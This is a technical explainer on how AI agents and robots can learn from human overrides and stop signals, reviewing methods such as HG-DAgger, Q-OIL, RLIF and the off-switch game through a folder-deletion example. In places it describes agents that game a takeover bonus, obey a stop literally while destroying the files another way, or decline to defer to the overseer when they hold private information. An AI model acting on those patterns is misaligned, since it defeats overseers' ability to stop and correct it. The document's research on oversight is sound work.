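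The full method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. These gains don't show that the labelling rule is right, because the robot also improved where nobody corrected it. It completed 50% more tasks per hour on T-shirts and shorts after two rounds without corrections, and reached 97% success on a test that required a shirt's collar to face up, also without corrections.

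Another difficulty is that an override can come well after the mistake that made it necessary. When Physical Intelligence's espresso robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle, it later struggles to fit the basket into the machine. An operator who takes over at that point demonstrates how to recover from a bad grip. Her action may be exactly right for that situation, but it doesn't show the robot how to grip the portafilter correctly in the first place. Likewise, an agent about to delete the wrong folder may have gone wrong ten steps earlier, when it misread a list of duplicates.

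### When the corrections are poor

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that adding corrections to the training data helps only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that poor corrections can make a robot worse. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a hook. In 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied widely where the task needed precision. A robot trained with HG-DAgger learned faster than the others in the first ten minutes, but its success rate on the knot later fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its training data.

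The paper's own method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the person's actions where people act consistently, and chooses actions by reward where they don't. The table shows each robot's success rate over 15 trials. In the last two columns, the experimenters moved the object while the robot was reaching for it or pushing it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, object moved | SiLRI, object moved |
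|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% | 100% | 7% | 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53% | 67% | 27% | 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53% | 100% | 27% | 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% | 87% | 27% | 80% |

SiLRI also learns from rewards, which HG-DAgger ignores, so the gap reflects more than the harm from bad corrections. A comparison of two operators on the block task comes closer to isolating that harm. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps to finish, and the unskilled one needed 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger averaged 63% success across the two, with a lower confidence bound of 40%, while SiLRI held steady at about 74%.

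### What people do when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this reading. Eight experienced robot operators each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, around 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and a value function, which let them evaluate every action by the robot or the person.

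People in the study reacted more to stalled progress than to single bad actions. Relative to the best action available, the robot's latest action was almost as good just before a takeover as at other times. But before takeovers, the value of the situation had stopped rising, or had fallen, over the preceding steps. A simulated overseer that steps in when progress stalls over nine steps identified 61% of the real takeovers, compared with 45% for one that reacts to single bad actions. Neither is a good predictor, since only 17.5% of the first one's alarms and 11% of the second one's matched a real takeover. Still, the robot's last action before a takeover is unlikely to be what the person wanted to correct.

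The quality of the corrections is stronger evidence against reading an override as a demonstration of the right action. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to the goal after each action by the number after the best action, so the best action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Human demonstrations of the tasks scored 1.91 on average, and actions during takeovers scored 3.16. Takeovers scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. In 83% of takeovers the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30% the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took over.

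Part of this gap may arise because people take over when things are going badly but demonstrate from a clean start. But even in the same situation, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. An agent that treated each correction as better than its own choice would have been wrong almost half the time for the participant at the bottom of that range.

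The researchers also compared the corrections with what the robot did in the same situations after training. The trained robot chose different actions, which the value function rated at least as highly. Because the people and the robot both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to strategy, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. But success rates don't measure speed, and slower human control could account for some of the difference. When there are two good strategies, a robot that imitates both may learn an incoherent mixture. For example, it may average a left and a right grasp, reach for the middle and miss.

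The study was small, and the participants steered a simulated arm with a hand controller that allowed only four kinds of movement, so people with better controls might do better. But the participants weren't novices, and the researchers had simplified the controls to make timely corrections easier.

### A bonus instead of a lesson

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, uses the person's action mainly as a suggestion about what to try. The robot learns from a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each step that the person controls. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try the person's action, but if that action doesn't lead to success, the task reward gradually outweighs the bonus. As the robot improves, people take over less often, so bonus steps make up less of the data and have less effect. The method also weakly favours copying the person's actions, because even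 a clumsy correction is usually a better guide than random exploration.

The bonus can end up rewarding the robot's mistake. In reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for the value of the situation it leads to. This is normally useful, since a good grasp can get credit for a later success. But here the robot's bad action led to the takeover. If the value of the situation at the takeover includes the bonus, the bad action and the actions before it get credit for the bonus.

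Suppose completing the task earns 1, the bonus is 0.1 per step, and rewards are discounted by 1% per step. A takeover that lasts 20 steps then adds about 1.8 to the value of the situation in which it starts, so the robot would gain more by getting stuck and waiting for help than by finishing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this with two estimates of how good an action a is in a situation s:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

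$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here r is the task reward, γ is the discount for delay (0.99 in the example), s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and b is zero unless the person was in control. The robot chooses its actions with the second estimate. Both estimates take the value of the next situation from the first estimate, which contains no bonuses, so the person's own action gains 0.1 but the action that made her take over gains nothing.

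In a toy problem on a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with a single estimate overvalued every square it had visited and got stuck, while a learner with two estimates reached its goal. In the simulated arm tasks, the two-estimate version performed about equally well across a fifty-fold range of bonuses, while the single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew. RLIF, another method in the comparison, instead penalises the robot for what it did just before a takeover.

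Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates with the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger learned something useful but fell behind because it relied too much on imitating poor corrections. On real two-armed robots, the researchers compared Q-OIL with a method that also mixes imitation and rewards but gives no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, and the other method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the other method, but that difference could be luck. People also controlled fewer of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18% compared with 25% on the backpack task and 11% compared with 24% on the coffee task.

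### When copying is the right response

How well copying the overseer works depends most on the overseer's skill. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the human with simulated overseers of varying quality. When the overseers always completed the task, HG-DAgger was competitive and most methods learned quickly. As the overseers got worse, the methods that copied them fell behind, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers. A designer who tests only with perfect simulated overseers could therefore conclude that copying works. The assumed timing of takeovers matters too, since HG-DAgger ranked higher when the simulated overseer reacted to single bad actions than with real people.

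Even an overseer who makes no mistakes can mislead an agent that has less information than she does. Suppose that 100 folders look identical to the agent, but the overseer knows which 20 she needs. She lets the agent delete the other 80 and takes over to archive the 20. Her choices are worth an average of +8.4 per folder. HG-DAgger records only takeovers, so the new data for these folders contain 20 examples of archiving and none of deletion. An agent that learns from them archives all 100, for an average of +2. If it had ignored her and deleted them all, it would have averaged +4. Under DAgger, she would have labeled every folder, including the 80 to delete, so the agent would at least have learned that she usually chose deletion.

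Copying the user's method also works better when the task has only one good solution. If the accounts must go to a particular archive under a particular name, the user's takeover shows the agent what to do. But if the user copies them to an external drive and the agent would have compressed them in place, both methods keep the accounts safe, so the agent has no reason to abandon its own. Combining the two could do harm. For instance, the agent might delete the original because it expects a copy on a drive the user has since unplugged.

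## The override as a bare "not this"

An agent can treat an override as evidence against the action its overseer stopped without treating it as evidence for what she did next. If she stops the deletion and archives the folder, the agent learns that deleting was wrong but draws no conclusion about archiving. This weaker reading assumes only that she can recognise a bad action, which is often easier than performing a good one, as when a passenger who can't drive sees that the car is drifting towards the kerb.

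The drawback is that the agent learns much less. Suppose it has ten actions for the folder and considers each equally likely to be best. One bit of information halves the possibilities. If the overseer shows it the best action, ten possibilities shrink to one, and the agent gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If she only says "not this one", ten shrink to nine, and it gains log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits. It might need nine rejections to find the best action by elimination.

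A rejection carries more information when the agent expected approval. If the agent was 80% sure that deletion was the best of the ten options, a reliable rejection carries log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits. But it also leaves the agent less certain about what to do, because the only options left are ones it had thought unlikely to be best.

### What "this" refers to

Suppose the overseer's laptop is slow, and she has asked the agent to free some space. The agent is deleting old project folders from a list. It reaches the one with her accounts while a backup is running, and she presses stop. At least five explanations could account for why she stopped it.

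| What she objects to | Her reason | What to do with this folder | What to do with the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last action | This folder holds the only copy of her accounts | Keep it | Delete it |
| The plan | She wants old projects archived | Archive it | Archive it |
| The timing | The backup hasn't finished | Delete it later | Delete it later |
| The goal | The laptop is slow for another reason | Leave it | Leave it |
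| The agent doing the task | She would rather sort the folders herself | Leave it to her | Leave it to her |

In all five cases, the agent should not delete this folder now, but what else it should do mostly depends on the case. If it takes "this" to mean the last action, it will go on to delete the next folder, which is right in only one of the five cases. If it pauses the whole list when she objected to a single folder, it loses some time, but that is usually a smaller loss than a second unwanted deletion.

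Events before the stop can help narrow down what the person objected to. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) argues that earlier methods concentrate on what the person does after stepping in and underuse the robot's behaviour beforehand. Its method builds comparisons from both. The last action alone is a poor guide, since people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over after progress had stalled.

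The overseer could also mark the worst stretch of the agent's run, much as Jeon and colleagues sketch a form of feedback in which a person picks out the best stretch of a robot's run. This would help distinguish a bad step from a bad plan. It would not help if she objected to the goal or wanted to do the task herself, because then no stretch would be worse than the others.

### What she could have done instead

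In the off-switch game, a shutdown order was stronger evidence when the overseer could have said "wait" instead. Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational choice, applies the same idea more generally. It treats any human signal, from a demonstration to a shutdown, as a choice from a set of options. To interpret the signal, the agent needs to know which options the person had and what behaviour each would have led to. The framework assumes that she is noisily rational:

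$$P(c)=\frac{e^{U(c)/\beta}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{U(c')/\beta}}$$

Here C is the set of options, U(c) is the utility of the behaviour that option c leads to, and β measures how noisy she is, as before. (Jeon and colleagues write the formula with the reciprocal of β.) If her only options are to stop the agent or let it go on, this is the formula from the off-switch game.

In the framework, if the person switches the robot off, it stays where it is for the rest of the task, and if they do nothing, it completes its planned course. The person is therefore judging the whole remaining plan. That assumption fits someone watching a robot arm swing towards a vase, but an overseer who sees only the next command on a list of thirty hasn't judged the other 29.

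Suppose the agent could also move the folder to an external drive, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. If she has only a stop button, the agent learns nothing about moving from her stop. If she also has a "move" button and is perfectly rational, her stop shows that moving is worth −10. If she has both buttons but β = 10, the agent's probability that moving is good falls from 50% to 35%.

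Her stop is also weaker evidence against the deletion when she has the extra button, because she might respond to a bad deletion by moving the folder instead. After the β = 10 overseer stops the agent, the chance that the deletion was good is 63%, compared with 55% when she had no other way to object. An agent that overlooked the "move" button would therefore be too sure that she disliked the deletion.

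Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid, where a robot must reach a goal without crossing lava. The simulated person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every correction leads through lava, so she does better to switch the robot off. A robot that considers the corrections she could have made instead becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout she does better to correct the path, and because she didn't switch the robot off, it learns that reaching the goal matters. But if the person chooses carelessly between the two kinds of feedback, a robot that assumes she chose carefully ends up with badly wrong beliefs.

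The agent can also be wrong about which options the overseer knew she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one (*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*). A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't know that the agent can archive folders might press stop, and the agent might conclude that she rejected archiving.

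In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed the person had too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many. They prove that these errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from the assumed set as from the real one and each error is as likely as its reverse. The worst results came when each set contained options the other lacked and the best option was one the person didn't really have. The robot could then infer the opposite of what the person wanted. The simulated people gave demonstrations rather than stops, so the results show how this inference can fail but not how often it would fail with overrides.

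People also judge an agent against what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to whether it did better or worse than expected. An overseer might therefore stop a good deletion because she expected the agent to start with a much larger folder of old videos.

### Penalising what led to the takeover

Robotics researchers have used the bare rejection as a training signal. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last second instead of learning to avoid such situations, as it should.

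With RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), the robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It learns by trial and error to avoid takeovers. The penalty spreads back to earlier actions, like the bonus that Q-OIL has to limit. In these experiments each step of delay discounts the penalty by 1%, so an action ten steps earlier that made the takeover inevitable incurs a penalty of about 0.9. This spread is useful here because the robot should avoid the whole series of actions that leads to the mistake.

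Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated overseers who were better at judging actions than at acting. An overseer usually took over when a separate value function scored her action higher than the robot's by some margin, and rarely otherwise. In the table, the pen scores are success rates for a robot hand turning a pen to a target position. The walker and hopper are simulated walking and hopping robots, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert. As a control, the researchers also ran RLIF with takeovers at random moments.

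| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weakest overseers, RLIF far outperformed both the overseers and HG-DAgger, which copies their corrections. The timing of takeovers clearly mattered, but it can't explain all of RLIF's performance, since the hopper robot still scored 75 when takeovers were random. That robot also started with recordings of 50 expert runs.

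The method depends heavily on the overseer's judgement. With the weakest walker overseer, the robot scored 103 when her value function came from an excellent policy, 67 when it came from a middling one and 34 when it came from a poor one. Luo and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also includes her judgement. The robot's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{judge}},\;V^*-V^{\text{act}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

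V\* is the value of the best policy, V^act is the value of the policy the overseer follows when she acts, and V^judge is the value of the policy behind her judgements. The last term grows with δ, the margin of error she tolerates before stepping in, and with ε, a measure of how often the robot's choices differ from those two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only V\* − V^act, so under DAgger her good judgement can't make up for poor skill.

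Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, including resets and computation, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. In a separate task, it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

A robot trained this way learns to avoid takeovers, which isn't quite the same as being useful. An agent asked to tidy a disk could get a perfect score by never touching a file, unless its overseer also steps in when it does nothing.

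### Counting what she let pass

RLIF gives no credit for a step that the overseer allows beyond the absence of a penalty. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat such a step as evidence that the robot was doing well enough. They assume that the overseer tolerates a range of behaviour, takes over as soon as the robot leaves that range, and brings it back. The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Its training data impose these constraints, where B is a fixed threshold:

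- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that she let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for the last few steps before she took over.
- Q(s, a_E) < Q(s, a′) while she was in control, where a_E is her action and a′ is any other.

Training penalises the robot for each violation in proportion to its size. The constraint on a_E treats her actions as demonstrations, but the method can work without it. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot can learn a near-optimal policy for staying within the tolerated range from emergency-stop presses alone, provided it retrains on the data from all rounds. Here "near-optimal" means close to the best that the robot's type of cost function allows.

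They also construct a case where copying the overseer's takeovers fails. A robot at a junction can turn left, where it gets into trouble and the overseer takes over, or right, where it has no trouble. If it learns only from her takeovers, it may become perfect at getting out of trouble and still turn left every time.

The designer still has to decide how many of the steps before an override count as "this". Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale car and marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car planned its steering that many steps ahead. On a sharp right turn, their method needed 311 steps of human control to learn to avoid collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. But HG-DAgger had trained mainly on abrupt recoveries and drove less smoothly. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217,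 compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver.

The human driver in these tests had trained to intervene as consistently as possible. In a separate simulation, an overseer with inconsistent standards limited how well either method performed. A simulated overseer who stepped in too readily kept the robot from making mistakes it could learn from, and one who rarely stepped in gave it too little feedback.

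### Extending the rejection forward

An overseer who stops one bad step has often prevented several more. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, therefore apply her rejection to situations that the robot was about to enter. Every second, a program predicts where the robot will go if it repeats its current action. The person sees this predicted path and takes over if it leads to a failure. The program then records that her action a⁺ was preferable to the robot's action a⁻, both in the current situation and in the next L predicted ones. For each of these situations s, training reduces the loss

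$$-\log\sigma\big(k\,[\log\pi(a^{+}\mid s)-\log\pi(a^{-}\mid s)]\big)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the robot chooses action a, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. The loss falls as the robot becomes more likely to choose a⁺ and less likely to choose a⁻. A separate loss trains it to copy the person's recorded actions.

If L is too small, the robot learns little about the dangers ahead, but if it is too large, the comparison may be wrong because the correct steering may change within half a second. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the robot's shortfall with one term for each problem. In their driving simulator, the best value of L was 4, or 0.4 seconds. For the disk-tidying agent, a larger L would extend the rejection of one deletion to more of the next folders on the list. That is correct if the overseer objects to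 the plan, but wrong if she objects only to losing her accounts.

With real human supervision, the driving agent completed 76% of test routes after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best competing method completed 46%. Expert Intervention Learning completed 1%, so its success with the small car doesn't extend to every driving task. All of Cai and colleagues' experiments were in simulation.

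### When she has shown the answer

If the overseer archives the folder herself, an agent that learns only "not deletion" seems to ignore the most useful part of what she did. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose ten options are equally likely to be best, and she picks the best one half the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Her choice then gives the agent about 0.74 bits of information, five times as much as a perfectly reliable "not this one". It is more informative than the rejection as long as she picks the best option more than about 26% of the time.

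In their main tests, none of the three methods learned from bare stops, because the training data also included what the overseers did after taking over. RLIF, which relies most on the rejection, also needs plenty of data. When Korkmaz and Bıyık compared methods using interventions from about 15 simulated runs, RLIF did well on only one of four tasks, possibly because it had too few samples.

Cai and colleagues used a simulated expert to measure how much each part of their method contributed. The full method succeeded 81% of the time. When they replaced the expert's action in each comparison with a random one, leaving mainly the rejection, success fell to 45%. When they replaced the rejected action instead, it fell to 38%. Without the separate training to copy the expert, it was 4%.

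So an agent that has seen a correction should use it but doesn't have to copy it. Only an agent that knows the overseer is right half the time gets the 0.74 bits. One that treats her choice as certain will be confidently wrong the other half of the time. A more modest conclusion is that her action was better than the agent's own. If all rankings of the ten options are equally likely, this comparison gives only 0.2 bits about which option is best, hardly more than the bare rejection, but it also identifies a specific alternative that is better than the agent's plan. Even this conclusion can be wrong, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that some people's corrections were better than the robot's action only about half the time.

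### Doing nearly the same thing again

An agent could also obey a rejection literally but defeat its purpose. After the overseer stops the deletion, the agent might move the folder to the recycle bin and empty the bin, or delete the files one by one. Both would destroy her accounts, though neither is the exact command she stopped.

Robotics has a physical version of this problem. When a person pushes a robot arm off its course, a robot that treats the push as a mere disturbance returns to its original path. *Learning Robot Objectives* (2017) shows that people then have to keep pushing. In its example, a person wants the arm closer to the table, and a robot that learns this from her push needs very little further correction.

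The remedy is to apply the rejection to outcomes as well as commands. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, a stop changes the agent's beliefs about what the person values. If she stops a robot from crossing a rug, the robot also lowers its estimate of every other route across the rug. An agent that thinks the overseer may want to keep the files will similarly lower its estimate of every method that destroys them. After a stop by the β = 10 overseer, emptying the recycle bin has the same expected utility as the original deletion, about −3.5. An agent that keeps only a list of forbidden commands might still empty the bin.

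The agent can also extend a rejection too far. The same stop might lead it to avoid all deletions, or all folders with "accounts" in the name, and nothing in the stop shows how much it was meant to rule out. Until the agent knows more, it has good reason to avoid other ways of causing the same loss, but much less reason to give up deleting duplicates.

### When silence counts as approval

The absence of a stop is good evidence that a step was fine only if the overseer was watching. If the discerning overseer watches every deletion, her silence raises the chance that a deletion was good from 80% to 97%. If she watches only one in five, and the agent can't tell which, her silence raises it only to 83%. Her stops become rarer, but each one is equally strong evidence because the ratio between her two stopping rates stays the same.

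Stepping in also takes effort. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the chance of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi(\text{advantage}-c)$$

where the advantage is how much better the overseer's action is than what she expects from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If c is 2, she takes over 16% of the time when the advantage is 1, and almost always when it is 5. Her silence therefore makes a serious mistake unlikely but says little about small ones. It is better evidence that the robot's behaviour was tolerable than that it was the best available.

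She decides before she sees the robot's action, so her silence signals approval only of what she expected. If she expects the agent to delete temporary files and it deletes her accounts, her silence is no evidence that she would have agreed to that. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately, and name this as a limitation. They also note that people may deliberately wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

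In a study with ten participants, people controlled the robot roughly 30–40% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted the takeovers better than a rule that always predicted silence or a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This supports learning from silence when someone is supervising a slow robot at close range.

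## The override as evidence of the overseer's uncertainty

An overseer may also stop a deletion because she can't tell whether it is safe. Suppose she sees that an agent is about to delete a folder called "old stuff" and presses stop because she has no time to open it. Her override is then evidence that she knew little and had a lot to lose, and it may contain no information about the folder.

This reading assumes only that the overseer has a rough idea of the risk and the stakes, and acts sensibly on it. She doesn't need to be able to recognise a bad action when she sees one.

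### The stopping threshold

Let b be what a good action gains her, L what a bad one loses, and p the probability she gives to its being bad. Letting the agent continue is worth (1 − p)b − pL to her on average, and stopping it is worth 0. She should therefore stop it when

$$p>\frac{b}{b+L}$$

In the folder case b is 10 and L is 20, so her threshold is one third. If she agrees with the agent that the risk is 20%, she lets the deletion go ahead. Now suppose a mistake would destroy ten years of accounts, so L is 190. The threshold falls to 5%, and at the same 20% risk she stops the agent, because continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 190 = −30.

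If she can't inspect the folders, they all look equally risky to her, so she stops every deletion, including the 80 in a hundred that are good. Her stop therefore leaves the agent's estimate that the deletion is good at 80%, as a random fault would, but unlike a fault it shows that her risk estimate was above her threshold. If the agent knows that she also puts the risk at 20%, it can infer that the harm to her from a mistake would be greater than 40.

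This should change the agent's plans even though it doesn't change its opinion of the folder. An agent that put the loss at 20 expected +4 from deleting. At the same 80%, any loss above 40 makes the expected utility negative. Stopping was therefore the right decision given what they both knew, although the deletion would probably have turned out fine. The agent should raise its estimate of the loss from a mistake, but it should not record this folder as one she wanted to keep.

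Doctors make the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes the standard version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. Stopping the agent corresponds to treatment, with a loss of b if nothing was wrong and a saving of L if something was.

### Pausing in order to look

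An overseer often has a third option, to pause the agent and open the folder before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. She leaves the patient untreated below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between.

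Suppose that looking into the folder takes time worth 1 to the overseer and always shows whether the deletion would do harm. With a possible loss of 20, looking is better than letting the agent continue if the risk is above 5%, and better than stopping it for good if the risk is below 90%. At a risk of 20%, continuing is worth 4, stopping for good 0, and looking 7. So she interrupts, though she would have let the deletion go ahead if she couldn't look.

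The range narrows if her inspection is unreliable. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, both thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test. If she misjudges one in ten good folders and one in ten bad ones, pausing is worthwhile only between about 11% and 73%.

When pausing an agent is easy, an overseer does it more often, and each pause is weaker evidence against the action. The overseer's decision after checking the work is much more informative. If she pauses the agent, checks the work and tells it to carry on, she has approved the action, and an agent that logs the pause as a rejection is mistaken.

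### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and tries to infer how she weighs the two possible mistakes. They scale the losses so that a false alarm counts as c and a missed problem as 1 − c. The best rule is then to say yes whenever the probability of a problem is at least c. For an overseer with a stop button, c equals b/(b + L).

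Clear cases don't reveal c, the overseer's loss from a wrong deletion. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't show how a person weighs freedom of movement against public health. Decisions about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result are more revealing, because people with different priorities will decide differently. Likewise, an overseer who knows what every folder contains will stop the bad deletions and pass the good ones, whether c is 20 or 190. But if she passes folders with a 10% risk of a wrong deletion and stops those with a 20% risk, c must be between 40 and 90.

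Laidlaw and Russell also prove how many decisions are enough to estimate c:

$$m\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

Here ε is the error the observer will accept, δ is the chance of a larger error, and p_c measures how many cases lie close to the overseer's threshold. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the agent needs 74 decisions to be 95% sure of her threshold to within five percentage points. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it needs about 740, and if every case is clear, no number is enough. Five points is also coarse when the stakes are high. From an estimate of 0 to 10%, the agent can infer only that she loses at least 90 from a mistake.

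The method requires the overseer's own estimate of the risk. The agent can't separate that estimate from her stakes using a single stop, since an overseer who fears a loss of 20 and puts the risk at 40% would stop it, and so would one who fears a loss of 190 and puts the risk at 20%. Laidlaw and Russell allow for people who ignore some of the available information, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An overseer who judges folders by their names does the same, and an agent that assumed she had read their contents would misjudge her stakes. If the observer knows what the person ignores, the same number of decisions is enough. If it doesn't, the number can grow with the square of the desired precision, and the proof needs a further technical condition.

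### People who stopped a robot that never failed

An experiment in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) supports this reading. People worked with a robot arm to clear objects from a table. The robot made no mistakes, so the overrides could not have tracked them. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself, which scored 0. The participants knew the scores, which determine the last column of the table.

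| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Risk above which she should step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed water bottle | +1 | 0 | none |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 33% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 25% |

In the main experiments, 201 people watched videos online and 20 worked beside a real robot. The robot always succeeded, but people still stepped in, most often for the glass. Even those who trusted it little generally let it take the bottles. The overridden actions would all have succeeded, so a robot that took the overrides as corrections would have wrongly concluded that it was bad at handling glass.

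People also overrode the robot less often after they had seen it succeed. One version of the robot went for the glass first. The other started with the bottles and left the glass until last, and people stepped in for the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real robot. The robot's ability was the same in both versions, but in the second, people had watched it succeed several times before it reached for the glass. The real-robot groups had only ten people each, and in the earlier data that the researchers used to model people's behaviour, taking trust into account improved the predictions only slightly.

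An override of this kind tends to preserve the uncertainty that caused it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats the robot's result as missing whenever the person makes the delivery herself, since nobody finds out how the robot would have done. Chen and colleagues found that trust stayed level or fell slightly after people stepped in. An overseer who stops every deletion never learns that 80% of them were fine, and she still won't learn it if the agent responds by no longer attempting deletions.

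Real thresholds may also be lower than the formula implies. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), more people chose to build a stable tower of cups than an unstable one, even though the unstable tower had the higher expected score.

### Deciding on a prediction

Two models from robotics and human-machine teamwork account for the overseer's limited knowledge when they predict an override. In the takeover formula that Korkmaz and Bıyık use for MILE, the overseer's expectations come from her mental model of the robot, which gives a probability to each action it might take. The formula doesn't include the action the robot was about to take, so in a given situation a takeover is equally likely whether that action was good or bad. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent will delete something worth 190 to her and an 80% chance that it will make a useful deletion worth 10, she values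 its next step at −30. She therefore takes over, even if the agent had in fact chosen to delete a folder of duplicates.

MILE trains two networks on the record of when people took over, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's mental model of that policy. A surprising takeover can therefore lead the system to revise its estimate of what the person expected, as well as the robot's policy. On a real robot arm fitting a block through a matching hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the imitation methods it was compared with improved little. The researchers had to tune the effort term and the amount of noise for each task, so the formula doesn't give a threshold that an agent could use across tasks.

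Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study "centaurs", teams of a human and a machine that act as one. Here the overseer does see the proposed action, and can allow it or replace it with her own at a cost c. The researchers assume that she is optimistic and expects the machine to agree with her from the next step on. They prove that she then overrides exactly when

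$$V-Q(a)>c$$

where V is the value of her own best action and Q(a) that of the machine's proposal, both according to her beliefs. For the folder, this raises the stopping threshold from b/(b + L) to (b + c)/(b + L). If overriding costs her 2 and a mistake costs 20, she puts up with a risk of up to 40% instead of 33%.

Seeing an action doesn't help the overseer much if she is wrong about its effects. In one simulation, the overseer greatly overestimated how often moves would fail, especially diagonal ones, and overrode a machine whose estimates were correct. The machine worked out her beliefs within about ten steps, then found moves she would allow. These moves did better than her own plan would have.

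### When the agent knows something she doesn't

If the agent has information that the overseer lacks, it may do better not to defer to her. In the original off-switch game, deferring to a rational overseer never does harm. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps her rational but gives each side private information. In its main example, an agent has code that will delete files for her. Only she knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

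| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

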